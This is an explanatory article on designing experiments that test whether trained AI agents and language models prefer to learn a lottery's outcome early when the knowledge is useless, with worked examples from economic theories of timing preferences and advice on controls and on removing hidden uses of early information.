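# How to test whether a trained AI agent prefers to learn outcomes early when the knowledge is useless to it

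## The question and the basic experiment

Some decision makers want to learn the result of an uncertain event as soon as possible, and others want to delay the news, even when they can't act on it. Economists call this a preference over the timing of the resolution of uncertainty. Its formal study goes back to *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978), which develops a theory of choice for people who rank lotteries partly by when the uncertainty resolves. We can ask the same question about trained AI agents with a small experiment.

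A computer draws a lottery that pays 20 points or nothing, with equal chance, and stores the result. The agent receives any points it has won at step ten, whatever it does. Its only choice is whether to see the result at step one or at step ten. In between, it cannot sell its claim to the points, change the draw or do anything else that affects its reward.

In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) ran a similar trial with people. Their lottery paid 20 cents or nothing with equal chance, and they told participants that their choices could not affect the outcome. Participants chose between a set of five cards whose majority colour revealed the outcome and a set whose colours were unrelated to it, then watched the chosen cards turn over during an 18-second wait. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to favour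 either set when both are free. Participants chose the informative set well over half the time when it was free, and across all the prices in the experiment they gave up 2.87 per cent of their available winnings to see it.

Whether trained agents do anything similar is mostly unknown. No published study appears to have given a language model the complete test, with a fixed lottery, a choice between learning the outcome early or late, and a price on either choice. Studies of how these models handle risk, delayed payment and tedious work are related but provide only indirect evidence.

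### Early, late and useless

In the basic trial, the agent chooses between seeing the result soon after the choice (the *early option*) and seeing it only when the payment arrives (the *late option*). A *timing preference* is a preference for having uncertainty resolved earlier or later when the outcomes, probabilities and payment dates are unchanged. In *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024) give the example of two lotteries that both pay 10 or 0 in a second period and differ only in whether the uncertainty resolves in the first period or the second. An agent can prefer early resolution, prefer late resolution, or be indifferent.

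The word "same" is important in that definition. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) compares one coin flip that fixes a person's consumption in every future period with a fresh flip in each period. The single flip settles everything at once, but it also makes all the periods good or all of them bad, which a risk-averse person dislikes. A choice between these gambles therefore reflects both a taste for early news and a distaste for lasting bad luck. The basic trial avoids this problem because both options concern the same draw.

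The *instrumental value* of information is how much more reward an agent can expect by acting on it than by acting without it. Suppose the agent in the trial could sell its claim at step five for 8 points. If it has not seen the result, it should keep the claim, which is worth 10 points on average. If it has seen the result, it should keep a winning claim and sell a losing one, for an average of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 8 = 14 points. Seeing the result early then has an instrumental value of 4 points, so it is sensible to choose the early option. Without the option to sell, the agent averages 10 points whether or not it has seen the result. The result is then *non-instrumental information*, which has zero instrumental value because the agent cannot use it to improve any later decision.

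### Learned agents, and what "preference" means for them

A *learned agent* is a system whose choices come from training rather than hand-written rules. One common kind is the reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error in an environment such as a game. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into its next action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Most training methods also apply *discounting*, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is slightly below one, so that distant rewards count for less.

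A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Further training teaches it to follow instructions. When a prompt asks for a choice between A and B, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this procedure has the same mathematical form as a standard economic model of noisy choice, with scores in place of utilities. The odds of A over B are exp((u_A − u_B)/τ), where u_A and u_B are their scores and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is.

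That form alone does not show that a model has preferences, which in this literature are stable patterns of choice and imply no feeling. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, which lets them leave aside whether the models are conscious or feel pleasure. They also made each model carry out the task it had picked, because what people say they would choose often differs from what they do choose, and the same may be true of models. A question about a hypothetical lottery would measure only a stated preference, so in a timing test an agent that picks the early option must actually get the result at step one and then go through the remaining steps.

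Stability is the harder part of the definition. Buchanan and Foster found that the twelve models they tested ranked investments consistently, but moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it. This affected choices only when the model was close to indifferent, as an agent that cares only about points would be between early and late news if the timing didn't affect its points. In an invented example with the temperature at 1, being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's score. A model that is otherwise indifferent then picks the first option 62 per cent of the time. If the model already favoured that option by 4, listing it first only raises its choice rate from 98.2 to 98.9 per cent. An experimenter who always listed the early option first could therefore mistake a habit of picking the first item for a timing preference.

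People's preferences about when to learn an outcome also change with how the choice is described. In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen (2020) found that participants preferred later news when she described the choice as a two-stage lottery and earlier news when she described it as a source of information, and that they paid to get what they preferred in both cases. A result from one wording therefore supports a conclusion only about that wording until other wordings give the same result.

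### Three things that look like a timing preference

Impatience about payment is the motive easiest to confuse with a wish for early news. *EconEvals (2025)*, a set of economic tests for language models, has each model choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and some other sum at a later date, and derives an implied annual interest rate from the answers. In that test, the options differ in when the money arrives. In the basic trial, the points arrive at step ten under both options, and only the timing of the news differs. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.60 of its face value, so the lottery is worth 0.5 × 20 × 0.60, or about 6 points, under either option. A different discount factor changes both values by the same amount, so impatience alone, however strong, gives an agent no reason to look early.

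Risk aversion should not affect the choice either, because the trial offers no sure payment and seeing the result early does not make the gamble any safer. Every model that Buchanan and Foster tested was risk averse, which suggests only that such a model might swap the lottery for a sure payment of somewhat less than 10 points. Some formal theories do tie timing preferences to risk aversion and to the willingness to shift consumption over time. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) measured all of these in the same people in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty* and found no significant correlation between the timing preferences that the theory predicted and the ones they observed. That is a good reason to measure the timing preference directly instead of calculating it from an agent's attitude to risk.

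Curiosity is closer to the preference being tested. The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) proposes calling a language-model agent curious only if it keeps a predictive model of the domain it is investigating, improves that model through interaction and uses it to choose its actions. The result of one fair draw doesn't improve such a model, because it carries no information about the next draw. An agent might therefore explore a new environment thoroughly and be indifferent to when it sees its lottery result. Curiosity can also mean an appetite for any fact at all, which a second lottery whose result does not affect the agent's reward can help to detect. If the agent is just as keen to see that result early, its choice in the basic trial is weak evidence of a specific interest in its own uncertain reward.

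### Why the trial is harder to run than it looks

The argument so far assumes that the early news has no use. That is difficult to arrange with people when the outcome is money. Someone who knows today what she will earn next month can plan her spending, so she should want to know early even if she has no timing preference. Meissner and Pfeiffer therefore replaced money with time. Participants' choices and a coin toss determined how long they would spend watching YouTube and how long on a deliberately dull task. They limited participants to YouTube because free use of the internet would have let them do other useful things. They concede that some use can never be fully excluded, and suggest reading their estimate as an upper bound.

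Early news can be useful in tests of artificial agents, although using game points that nobody can spend seems like an advantage. If a reinforcement-learning agent keeps its memory from one trial to the next and the draws follow some pattern, early results may help it later. A language model that chooses for a user, as in *EconEvals*, may pick the early option because the user could make plans.

The agent may also have *learned to expect* information to be useful, even though it isn't here. Information helps in most training tasks, so a policy that learned to look before acting may keep looking in a trial where there is nothing left to decide. Similarly, a language model has read a lot of text in which finding out early is sensible. Such an agent reliably picks the early option. Deciding whether to call this a timing preference or a habit carried over from training is one of the main difficulties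 in this subject, and it requires more evidence than the choice rate.

Or the agent may fail to work out that the news is useless. To do so, it has to reason backwards from the end of the trial and check that no decision along the way depends on the result. *Paying For Confidence (2010)* reports that people in experiments paid for information on whether a decision they were about to make was likely to be the best one, although the information would not change the decision. Extra treatments suggested that the likely cause was neither a failure of backward reasoning nor a liking for information as such. The participants seemed to want to feel more confident in their decision. The basic trial removes that motive by assigning the agent a lottery instead of letting it choose one.

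According to *Beliefs and Utility* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2016), a clean experiment needs an event that the subject cannot influence, full control over when the subject takes in the information, and an outcome that matters to the subject and comes at a known time. In their experiment, the outcome was a series of electric shocks at minute 15, and an experimenter showed participants the result in person at minute 0 or minute 12. Most chose to know sooner. Later news became more attractive when participants had a quiz to occupy them during the wait, so what subjects do while they wait matters as well as how long they wait. With a trained agent, the experimenter can replace the face-to-face meeting with a check that the agent received the result at the right step and can report what the result means.

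### The steps of a full test

1. **Predict.** Before any run, write down what different kinds of agent would choose. An agent that only maximises expected reward is indifferent when both options are free, and should refuse to pay for either.

2. **Build.** Construct the trial so that early news is useless, and decide how the news arrives. *One-shot resolution* settles the uncertainty with a single signal, while *gradual resolution* uses several partial signals over time, like the cards in the experiment by Bennett and colleagues. Their design also shows the use of an *informative cue*, a signal during the wait that predicts the outcome, and an *uninformative cue*, which looks alike but predicts nothing. With both on offer, an agent cannot favour the early option merely because it gives it something to look at.

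3. **Price.** A free choice forces an indifferent agent to pick something. Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2020), in *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, had people choose whether to open a set of boxes, one of which held a prize, at the start or at the end of a fixed wait of 120 seconds. In this one-shot version 64 per cent chose the start. Yet about 24 per cent of the participants would switch from their first choice, whichever it was, for one cent. A *price ladder* brings this out by making one option steadily more expensive until the agent switches. The switching point gives the *timing premium*, the largest share of reward the agent would give up to get the early option instead of the late one. It is negative for an agent that prefers the late option.

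4. **Run.** Give the agent many trials, with the order and labels of the options varied, and include cases with a known answer. A *positive control* is a case in which a sound test must find an effect. Restoring the chance to sell the claim for 8 points makes one, because early news is then worth 4 points. A *negative control* is a case in which a sound test must find nothing, for example two options with different names that reveal the result at the same step.

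5. **Rule out alternatives.** Check whether position, wording, a misunderstanding of the rules, a habit from training or a hidden use for the news could produce the same choices.

6. **Infer.** Estimate the timing premium and its uncertainty for each agent separately, since an average can hide a good deal. Meissner and Pfeiffer's participants would give up 4.52 per cent of their consumption, on average, to have the uncertainty settled five weeks sooner, but most of them were indifferent and a minority with strong preferences accounted for most of the figure.

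## What different kinds of agent would choose

Several theories of choice predict that an agent will take the early option, but for unrelated reasons. The agent may dislike risk more than it dislikes uneven rewards over time, incur a small penalty for each step it spends not knowing, or enjoy looking forward to a win. To tell these agents apart, a tester needs to know how each would choose when the wait is longer, when the possible outcome is a loss instead of a prize, and when the information arrives in pieces.

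### An agent that only counts reward

An agent that maximises expected discounted reward has no reason to prefer either option. Under the late option, it values its position at E[G], the average of G over the possible draws, where G is the discounted sum of its rewards. Under the early option, its valuation will move to E[G | S] once it sees S, the news about the lottery. But it has to choose before it sees S, and the average of E[G | S] over the possible news is also E[G], by the law of iterated expectations.

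With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, a winning result at step one would raise the value of the claim from about 6 points to about 12, and a losing result would reduce it to zero, so the average is still about 6. The tie between learning early and learning late is exact, and it holds for any odds, prize, discount factor and length of wait, as long as the news doesn't change any later action.

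A risk-averse agent that maximises the expected square root of its points is also indifferent, because it values the lottery at 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, whether it learns the outcome early or late. Lu and colleagues quote the econometrician John Rust, who pointed out that standard models imply this indifference, while people seem to have definite preferences about when uncertainty resolves.

When the two options are equal in theory, a trained network's estimates of their values will still differ by some small error, so an agent that always takes the higher estimate may pick the early option in every trial. The same agent, retrained from a different random start, may always pick the late one. Either way, the agent should refuse an option once choosing it means losing clearly more reward than the estimation error.

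In *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, Chew and Epstein (1989) prove that an agent must rank lotteries by expected utility if it is both consistent and indifferent to when it learns the outcomes. Consistent here means that the agent will not later regret a choice for reasons it could have foreseen. A consistent agent that violates expected utility must therefore care about timing in at least some choices. A learned agent may not be consistent, in which case the theorem does not constrain it.

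### Preferences that depend on when the uncertainty resolves

Kreps and Porteus assume consistency but not indifference to timing. Gul and colleagues give a compact version of Kreps and Porteus's theory that fits the basic trial. Suppose winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. The agent's value at the earlier date is u₁ applied to its expected utility at the later date, where u₁ is an increasing function with u₁(0) = 0 and u₁(1) = 1. If the news comes early, the agent's value at the earlier date is 1 or 0 with equal chance, so the early option is worth 0.5. If the news comes late, the agent still has an expected utility of 0.5 while it waits, so the late option is worth u₁(0.5).

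The agent's choice now depends on the shape of u₁. If u₁(x) = x², the late option is worth 0.25 and the agent prefers early news. If u₁(x) = √x, the late option is worth about 0.71 and the agent prefers to wait. If u₁ is a straight line, the options tie again. In general, an agent prefers early news if u₁ is convex (curves upwards) and late news if it is concave. If u₁ lies above the straight line at 1/3 and below it at 2/3, the agent prefers late news when its chance of winning is 1/3 and early news when it is 2/3.

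Chew and Epstein measure the strength of the preference by how much higher the chance of winning must be in the late lottery for the agent to value both options equally. The agent with u₁(x) = x² would value a late lottery with a 71 per cent chance of winning the same as an early one with a 50 per cent chance, because 0.71² is about 0.5. This measure is useful when the tester doesn't know how the agent values extra points.

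For a longer stream of rewards, Stanca writes the theory as a recursion:

V_t = u(c_t) + b φ⁻¹(E[φ(V_{t+1})])

Here c_t is the reward at date t (consumption, in the economists' version), u turns it into utility, b is a discount factor and φ is a curved function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. The term φ⁻¹(E[φ(V_{t+1})]) is a *certainty equivalent*, the sure future value that the agent finds as good as the uncertain one.

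Timing matters because it changes the order of two operations. When the news is late, the agent first takes the certainty equivalent of the lottery alone, then adds the rewards from the wait. When the news is early, it first adds those rewards to the good and bad branches separately, then takes the certainty equivalent. If φ is curved, the two orders generally give different values.

### The Epstein-Zin form, worked through

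Economists mostly use one version of this recursion, from Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*:

V = [(1 − b)c^r + b(E[V′^a])^(r/a)]^(1/r)

V′ is the value at the next date, b lies between 0 and 1, and the exponents a and r are below 1 and nonzero. The agent's relative risk aversion is 1 − a. Its elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1/(1 − r), which measures how readily it accepts uneven rewards over time in return for a higher total. The agent prefers early resolution when its relative risk aversion is greater than the reciprocal of that elasticity, which means 1 − a > 1 − r, or a < r.

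In this example, an agent gets 4 points at date 0, 4 at date 1, and then 1 or 9 with equal chance at date 2. With b = 0.5, r = 0.5 and a = −1, its risk aversion and elasticity are both 2. Its risk aversion exceeds the reciprocal of its elasticity, 0.5, so it should want to know the outcome early. At the last date, V equals the reward.

If the agent learns the result at date 1:

- After good news, its value at date 1 is [0.5 × √4 + 0.5 × √9]² = 6.25. After bad news, it is [0.5 × √4 + 0.5 × √1]² = 2.25.
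- With a = −1, the certainty equivalent is the harmonic mean of 6.25 and 2.25, which is about 3.31.
- Its value at date 0 is [0.5 × √4 + 0.5 × √3.31]², or about 3.65.

If it learns the result at date 2:

- The certainty equivalent of 9 and 1 is 1.8.
- Its value at date 1 is [0.5 × √4 + 0.5 × √1.8]², or about 2.79.
- Its value at date 0 is [0.5 × √4 + 0.5 × √2.79]², or about 3.37.

Scaling every reward scales V by the same factor, so the timing premium can be calculated from the ratio of the two values. It is 1 − 3.369/3.646, or about 7.6 per cent of all rewards. If a is raised to 0.5, the same as r, both options are worth exactly 4 and the premium is zero. If the original exponents are swapped, so that r = −1 and a = 0.5, the late option is worth 4.00 and the early one 3.60, which gives a premium of about −11 per cent.

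Epstein and Zin mainly wanted to vary dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption independently, since the standard model describes both with a single curve. A preference about when to learn outcomes was a by-product. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) show in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* that standard models cannot in general combine this separation with both consistency over time and indifference to timing, although they find conditions under which all three hold in a common portfolio problem.

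Studies disagree on whether people's other choices predict a preference for early resolution. In *Do Individuals Have Preferences Used in Macro-Finance Models?*, participants whose other choices implied this preference did choose early resolution more often, but Meissner and Pfeiffer did not find this.

### Why the wait needs a reward of its own

The basic trial pays nothing before step ten, so an agent with Epstein-Zin preferences would behave as if it had no timing preference, even if it had a strong one. When c = 0 and r is above zero, the formula reduces to V = b^(1/r) × (E[V′^a])^(1/a). Each step of waiting then multiplies the good and bad branches by the same constant. The certainty equivalent scales by that constant too, so the value is the same whether the agent takes the certainty equivalent first or last. In the three-date example, replacing the two payments of 4 with zeros gives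 0.1125 for both options.

The remedy is to give the agent the same fixed reward at every step of the wait, whichever option it picks. The news is still useless, but the agent now has other rewards to combine with the lottery. The losing outcome should also carry a small positive reward. When a is negative, a single branch worth zero makes the certainty equivalent of the whole lottery zero, so a lottery that yields 20 or nothing produces implausibly extreme predictions.

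A suitable version gives 4 points at each of steps one to nine, then 1 or 9 at step ten. An agent with b = 0.9 and the original exponents, choosing just before step one, would give up about 5.6 per cent of its rewards to learn the result at step one instead of step five, and about 14.7 per cent to learn it at step one instead of step ten. So the premium grows with the delay. Its sign depends only on a and r, not on the odds or the size of the prizes.

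The power form cannot handle negative rewards. A tester who wants to include losses can deduct them from the fixed payments so that every total stays positive, or use the exponential version that Lu and colleagues describe, which allows negative payoffs. Unlike Epstein-Zin preferences, the general theory of Kreps and Porteus allows a preference for early news when the wait is unpaid, as with the agent whose u₁(x) = x². A clear preference for the early option in an unpaid wait therefore counts against Epstein-Zin preferences but not against the wider Kreps-Porteus family.

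### How large the premium could be

In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) used the timing premium to check models of the stock market. They imagine a person whose consumption grows forever at an uncertain rate and who learns each period's consumption only when it arrives. The premium is the share of present and future consumption she would give up to have all the risk resolved next month, at date 1. It equals 1 − U₀/U₀*, where U₀ is her utility when she learns gradually and U₀* is her utility when she learns everything at date 1.

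The parameters came from models that finance economists had fitted to asset prices, with relative risk aversion of 7.5 or 10 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1 or 1.5. The premium for learning early was between 20 and 31 per cent. Shocks to growth persist in those models, so a small piece of news changes the outlook for many years. When growth was independent from month to month, the premium fell to 9.5 per cent for the person with risk aversion of 10 and elasticity of 1.5. It was slightly negative for people with low enough risk aversion and elasticity. Persistence also matters in models of rare economic disasters. With the same preferences, the premium was 22 per cent when the probability of disaster was constant and 42 per cent when changes in that probability persisted.

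One special case has a short formula. If the elasticity is 1 and the growth rates are independent and normally distributed with variance s², the premium is

1 − exp[a b² s² / (2(1 − b²))]

The share a person would give up is positive when a is negative, and it rises with risk aversion, variance and patience. Average growth doesn't affect it in this case, so people with excellent or poor prospects would give up the same share.

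Epstein and colleagues think that premiums of 20 to 40 per cent are implausible for news that nobody can use, though they admit that this judgement rests on introspection and that others may disagree. Introspection doesn't help with a trained agent, but their calculation does. The predicted premium depends on both the agent and the stream of rewards, so a tester should compute it for the stream in the trial. The 20 or 30 per cent from models of lifetime consumption shouldn't be reused, because those figures come from risks that compound for decades.

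### A cost for every uncertain step

On a simpler account, not knowing is unpleasant, or bad in some other way, for as long as it lasts. *Anxiety and Decision Making with Delayed Resolution of Uncertainty* (1999) adds a term to the value of a gamble for the psychological effect of leaving it unresolved, and calls that term anxiety. In the simplest version for a trained agent, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step it spends uncertain. Learning the outcome at step one instead of step ten avoids nine of these steps, so it is worth 0.9 points. The lottery gives 10 points on average, so the timing premium is 9 per cent.

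This agent's premium is proportional to the delay, and it is the same whether the lottery involves a possible prize or a possible loss. A partial signal halfway through helps only if the penalty for waiting depends on how uncertain the agent is. Suppose a signal at step five moves the chance of winning from 50 per cent to either 75 or 25. If the agent incurs the full penalty at each step until it is certain, the total is still 0.9. If the penalty is proportional to the variance of the outcome, it falls to 0.075 for each of the last five steps, and the total is 0.775.

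Three changes to the trial separate a fixed cost per step from Epstein-Zin preferences. If the tester doubles every reward, the Epstein-Zin agent offers the same share as before, while the agent with a fixed cost still offers 0.9 points, which is now only 4.5 per cent of the lottery. (A cost that grows with the stakes would spoil this comparison.)

The tester can also make the two outcomes equally good. Chew and Epstein imagine a student about to go on holiday who knows that one of two universities has made a job offer and likes both equally. They expect more people to be indifferent about when they learn which university it is than about when they learn whether they passed an exam. In the trial, the lottery could award either 10 red points or 10 blue points of equal value. A Kreps-Porteus agent then has no reason to give up anything for early news, but an agent that dislikes any unresolved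 question still does.

The remaining change is to fix the news at step ten and ask what sure payment at that step the agent would accept instead of the lottery. The agent with the fixed cost values the lottery at 9.1 points with nine uncertain steps to go, and at 9.8 points at step eight, with two to go. Epstein and colleagues point out that recursive utility rules out this kind of shift, which they regard as a form of dynamic inconsistency. In the three-date example above, the agent would swap the late lottery for a sure 1.8 at either of the first two dates. For the same reason, they argue, anxiety cannot justify a timing premium in the Epstein-Zin model, even though it is the most obvious explanation.

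### Looking forward and dreading

*Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility to people who have feelings about an outcome before they learn it, such as pleasure in looking forward to a prize. The paper shows that such feelings can make choices inconsistent over time. For a trained agent, "anticipation" need only mean that it chooses as if each step of the wait brought a bonus or penalty that depends on what it currently expects.

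An agent that enjoys looking forward to a win doesn't necessarily prefer to know early. Suppose it gets a bonus at each step of 0.2 points times its current chance of winning. Over nine steps, the late option brings 9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 points. The early option brings 1.8 points after a win and nothing after a loss, which also averages 0.9. This tie also follows from the law of iterated expectations.

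The agent prefers one time over the other only if its bonus is a nonlinear function of the chance of a good outcome. If the bonus depends on the square of that chance, the early option brings 0.9 and the late option 0.45, so the agent prefers to learn early. If it depends on the square root, the early option still brings 0.9 but the late option brings about 1.27, so the agent prefers to learn late. With the squared bonus, a partial signal at step five, which moves the chance to 75 or 25 per cent, brings about 0.51, only a little more than the 0.45 with no signal.

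For a lottery that takes away either 20 points or nothing, the bonus becomes a penalty for dread. Suppose this penalty is also proportional to the square of the chance, so that waiting for a certain loss is four times as bad as waiting with an even chance of one. Early news then brings an average penalty of 0.9, and late news 0.45. The same curve therefore makes the agent seek early news of prizes and put off news of losses, and a longer wait strengthens both tendencies. Lu and colleagues give the human parallel of a patient who would rather learn of a fatal disease later.

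Bad prospects after a long delay are thus the best test for separating anticipation from an aversion to uncertainty. A tester who offers only prizes cannot tell the two apart. The paper *Do you want to know a secret?* makes the same comparison and notes that the two accounts predict much the same choices for good outcomes and short delays. Its participants still chose information about bad outcomes after long delays, which fits an aversion to uncertainty better.

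### News in pieces

Some agents care about how the news arrives but not when. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) models people who watch uncertainty resolve for entertainment, as in a mystery novel or a football match. A period has more *suspense* when the agent's next belief has a higher variance, and more *surprise* when the agent's current belief is further from its previous one.

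In their model, utility rises with the variance of each movement in the chance of winning, but at a diminishing rate. Suppose suspense is the square root of that variance. A single signal in the basic trial moves the chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 or 0, which has a variance of 0.25 and gives a suspense of 0.5. The suspense is the same whether the signal comes at step one or step ten, so the agent is indifferent between them. With the halfway signal, the two movements have variances of 0.0625 and 0.1875, and their square roots add up to about 0.68. This agent therefore prefers gradual news. An agent that seeks surprise does too, because surprise, measured by the average total movement, rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Gul and colleagues note that the model can produce a preference between early and late single signals if the agent gives some periods more weight than others.

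*Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) studies the opposite preference. Its decision maker does not care whether a single signal comes early or late but dislikes partial information. Dillenberger defines the *gradual resolution premium* as the amount this person would pay to replace a gradual lottery with a single-stage one.

Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion shows how such a taste can arise. The agent values a lottery at its average minus a penalty for outcomes below the lottery's own value. If the penalty equals the expected shortfall, the value x of the basic lottery solves x = 10 − 0.5x, which gives 6.67 points. With the halfway signal, the agent first values a 75 per cent chance of winning at 12 points and a 25 per cent chance at 2.86. It then treats those two values as prizes in a new lottery and applies the same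 penalty, which gives 5.90. It would give up about 0.76 points to avoid the intermediate news, because each piece of news is another chance to be disappointed.

Dillenberger assumes indifference to the timing of a single signal to isolate this effect, but he expects real people to prefer both learning early and learning everything at once. He imagines an anxious student who wants the final exam grade as soon as possible but would rather wait for it than receive the marks question by question. When Epstein and colleagues added disappointment aversion to a recursive model with consumption along the way, the agent did prefer early resolution. The premium was roughly double the Epstein-Zin figure under one calibration and much larger under another.

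The kind of partial news matters as well. Gul and colleagues consider three boxes, one of which belongs to the agent. The boxes are opened one at a time, with the agent's last. If only one box holds a prize, the first opening either rules out a win or raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2. If two boxes hold prizes, the first opening either guarantees a win or lowers the chance from 2/3 to 1/2. The Kreps-Porteus, suspense and surprise models imply that an agent that prefers gradual news to immediate news in one of these cases must also prefer it in the other.

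The participants did not behave that way, and Gul and colleagues explain the difference with *peak-trough utility*, which scores each path of beliefs by an average over the periods, plus extra weight on its highest and lowest points. With a straight-line valuation and a weight of 0.2 on the peak, gradual news in the one-prize case is worth more than immediate news by 0.2/18 of the prize, or about 1.1 per cent. In the two-prize case, the peak has no effect, and an agent with a positive weight on the lowest point prefers to hear at once. A tester who includes gradual news therefore needs both the one-prize and two-prize versions.

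### Predictions for the test

A tie in the basic trial does not show that an agent only counts reward, because suspense seekers, agents that dislike partial news, and Epstein-Zin agents that receive no reward during the wait would also tie. The table assumes a fixed reward at each step of the wait, and a fair lottery except in columns that vary the prospects. "Gradual" means a partial signal halfway and the full result at step ten.

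| Agent | Early or late single signal | Longer wait | Good or bad prospects | Gradual news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected discounted reward | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Kreps-Porteus, general form | Early if u₁ is convex, late if concave | Depends on u₁ | Can reverse if u₁ is convex in some places and concave in others | Between early and late if u₁ is convex or concave throughout |
| Epstein-Zin | Early if a < r, late if a > r; tie if the wait is unpaid and r > 0 | Stronger preference in the worked example | Direction stays the same | Between early and late |
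| Fixed cost per uncertain step | Early | Premium grows in proportion | No difference | No better than late, or slightly better if the cost falls with the variance |
| Anticipation with a squared bonus or penalty | Early for prizes | Stronger preference | Late for losses | Between early and late |
| Suspense or surprise | Tie, unless some periods count for more | Tie | No difference between mirror-image odds | Preferred to a single signal |
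| Averse to partial news (Dillenberger) | Tie, by assumption | Tie | Tie | Worse than a single signal |
| Peak-trough | Early if the valuation of beliefs is convex, late if concave | Depends on the share of the wait spent knowing | Direction stays the same if the curve bends one way throughout | Depends on whether the partial news can end hope or guarantee a win |

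## Making early information useless for every later decision

The predictions in the table hold only if early information cannot help the agent earn more, so a tester has to find and remove every use for it before inferring a preference from the agent's choices.

The instrumental value of a signal S is

V(S) = max_π E[G, with S] − max_π E[G, without S]

where G is the total reward and π is the agent's policy. In the first term the policy may depend on the signal, and in the second it may not. Both terms assume the best possible policy, so the formula counts every use of the signal until the end of the experiment, including uses that the tester has not thought of. A minimal example comes from van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. A bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches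 the bit. It always succeeds if it sees the bit and succeeds half the time if it doesn't, so seeing the bit is worth 0.5.

### When a signal is worth nothing

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, states the result as an inequality, which in slightly different notation is

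Σ_e p(e) max_a E[u(a) | e] ≥ max_a E[u(a)]

The agent sees signal e before choosing the best action a on the left side, and chooses without seeing it on the right. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has seen the signal can still do what it would have done without it. The two sides are equal only when one action is best for every signal.

Neth's example is a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so it is better not to bet. A weather report would make one of the horses 75 per cent likely to win, and a bet on that horse would then gain 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = $0.25 on average, so the report is worth 25 cents. If the report raised the favourite's chance to only 60 per cent, a bet would still lose 20 cents on average, and not betting would be best whichever horse was the favourite. The report would then be worth nothing,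 even though it helps to predict the winner.

That second version would be a poor basis for a timing test, because a risk-seeking agent might bet at 60 per cent, and a tester doesn't know a trained agent's utilities in advance. It is safer to give the agent only one available action after the signal, since that action is then the best one whatever the agent's utilities are.

In the basic trial, the computer draws the outcome before the agent chooses, and nothing the agent does after the cue affects its reward. The result of one trial must not affect the next. Both options must have the same payment date, length of wait and amount of work.

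These conditions are strict because any remaining decision could give the agent a use for early news. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems*, prove that news that tends to arrive earlier is at least as good for the agent in every problem where it acts in each period and its total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each period. They also point out that information, unlike a prize, stays useful after it arrives. If early news comes nine steps before late news, the agent has nine chances to use it.

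The previous section recommended a fixed reward at each step of the wait, which is harmless as long as the agent can't affect it. A tester might also want to give the agent a choice during the wait. Suppose that at step five it chooses between 4 points for sure and an even chance of 9 or nothing. The gamble yields 4.5 points on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it whether or not it has won the lottery, and the early result is useless to it.

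But an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total points would choose differently after a win and after a loss. After a win, with 20 points coming, it values the gamble at 4.93 and the sure payment at 4.90. After a loss, with nothing coming, it values the gamble at 1.5 and the sure payment at 2. Knowing the result therefore raises its expected utility slightly, from 3.45 to 3.46, so it would choose the early option every time both options were free, even though it has no timing preference.

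### Quitting a losing trial

Early information becomes much more useful if the agent can quit a trial at any moment and immediately start another. Suppose the lottery still gives 20 points or nothing after ten steps. Under the late option, the agent earns an average of 10 points every ten steps, or 1.0 per step. Under the early option, it sees the result at step one and quits if it has lost, so half of its trials last ten steps and half last one, for an average of 5.5 steps. It still earns an average of 10 points per trial, so its reward rises to 10/5.5, or about 1.82 points per step.

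An agent that maximises reward per step would thus choose the early option even if the option reduced every prize by up to 45 per cent. The effect also depends on when the cue arrives:

| Cue arrives at | Average length of a trial | Reward per step | Largest cut in prizes worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5.5 steps | 1.82 | 45% |
| Step 5 | 7.5 steps | 1.33 | 25% |
| Step 10 | 10 steps | 1.00 | None |

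The last column falls by 5 percentage points for each step of delay. An agent with a fixed penalty for each uncertain step would produce the same straight line, so a tester who overlooked the exit could fit that model to the data very well and wrongly conclude that the agent has such a penalty.

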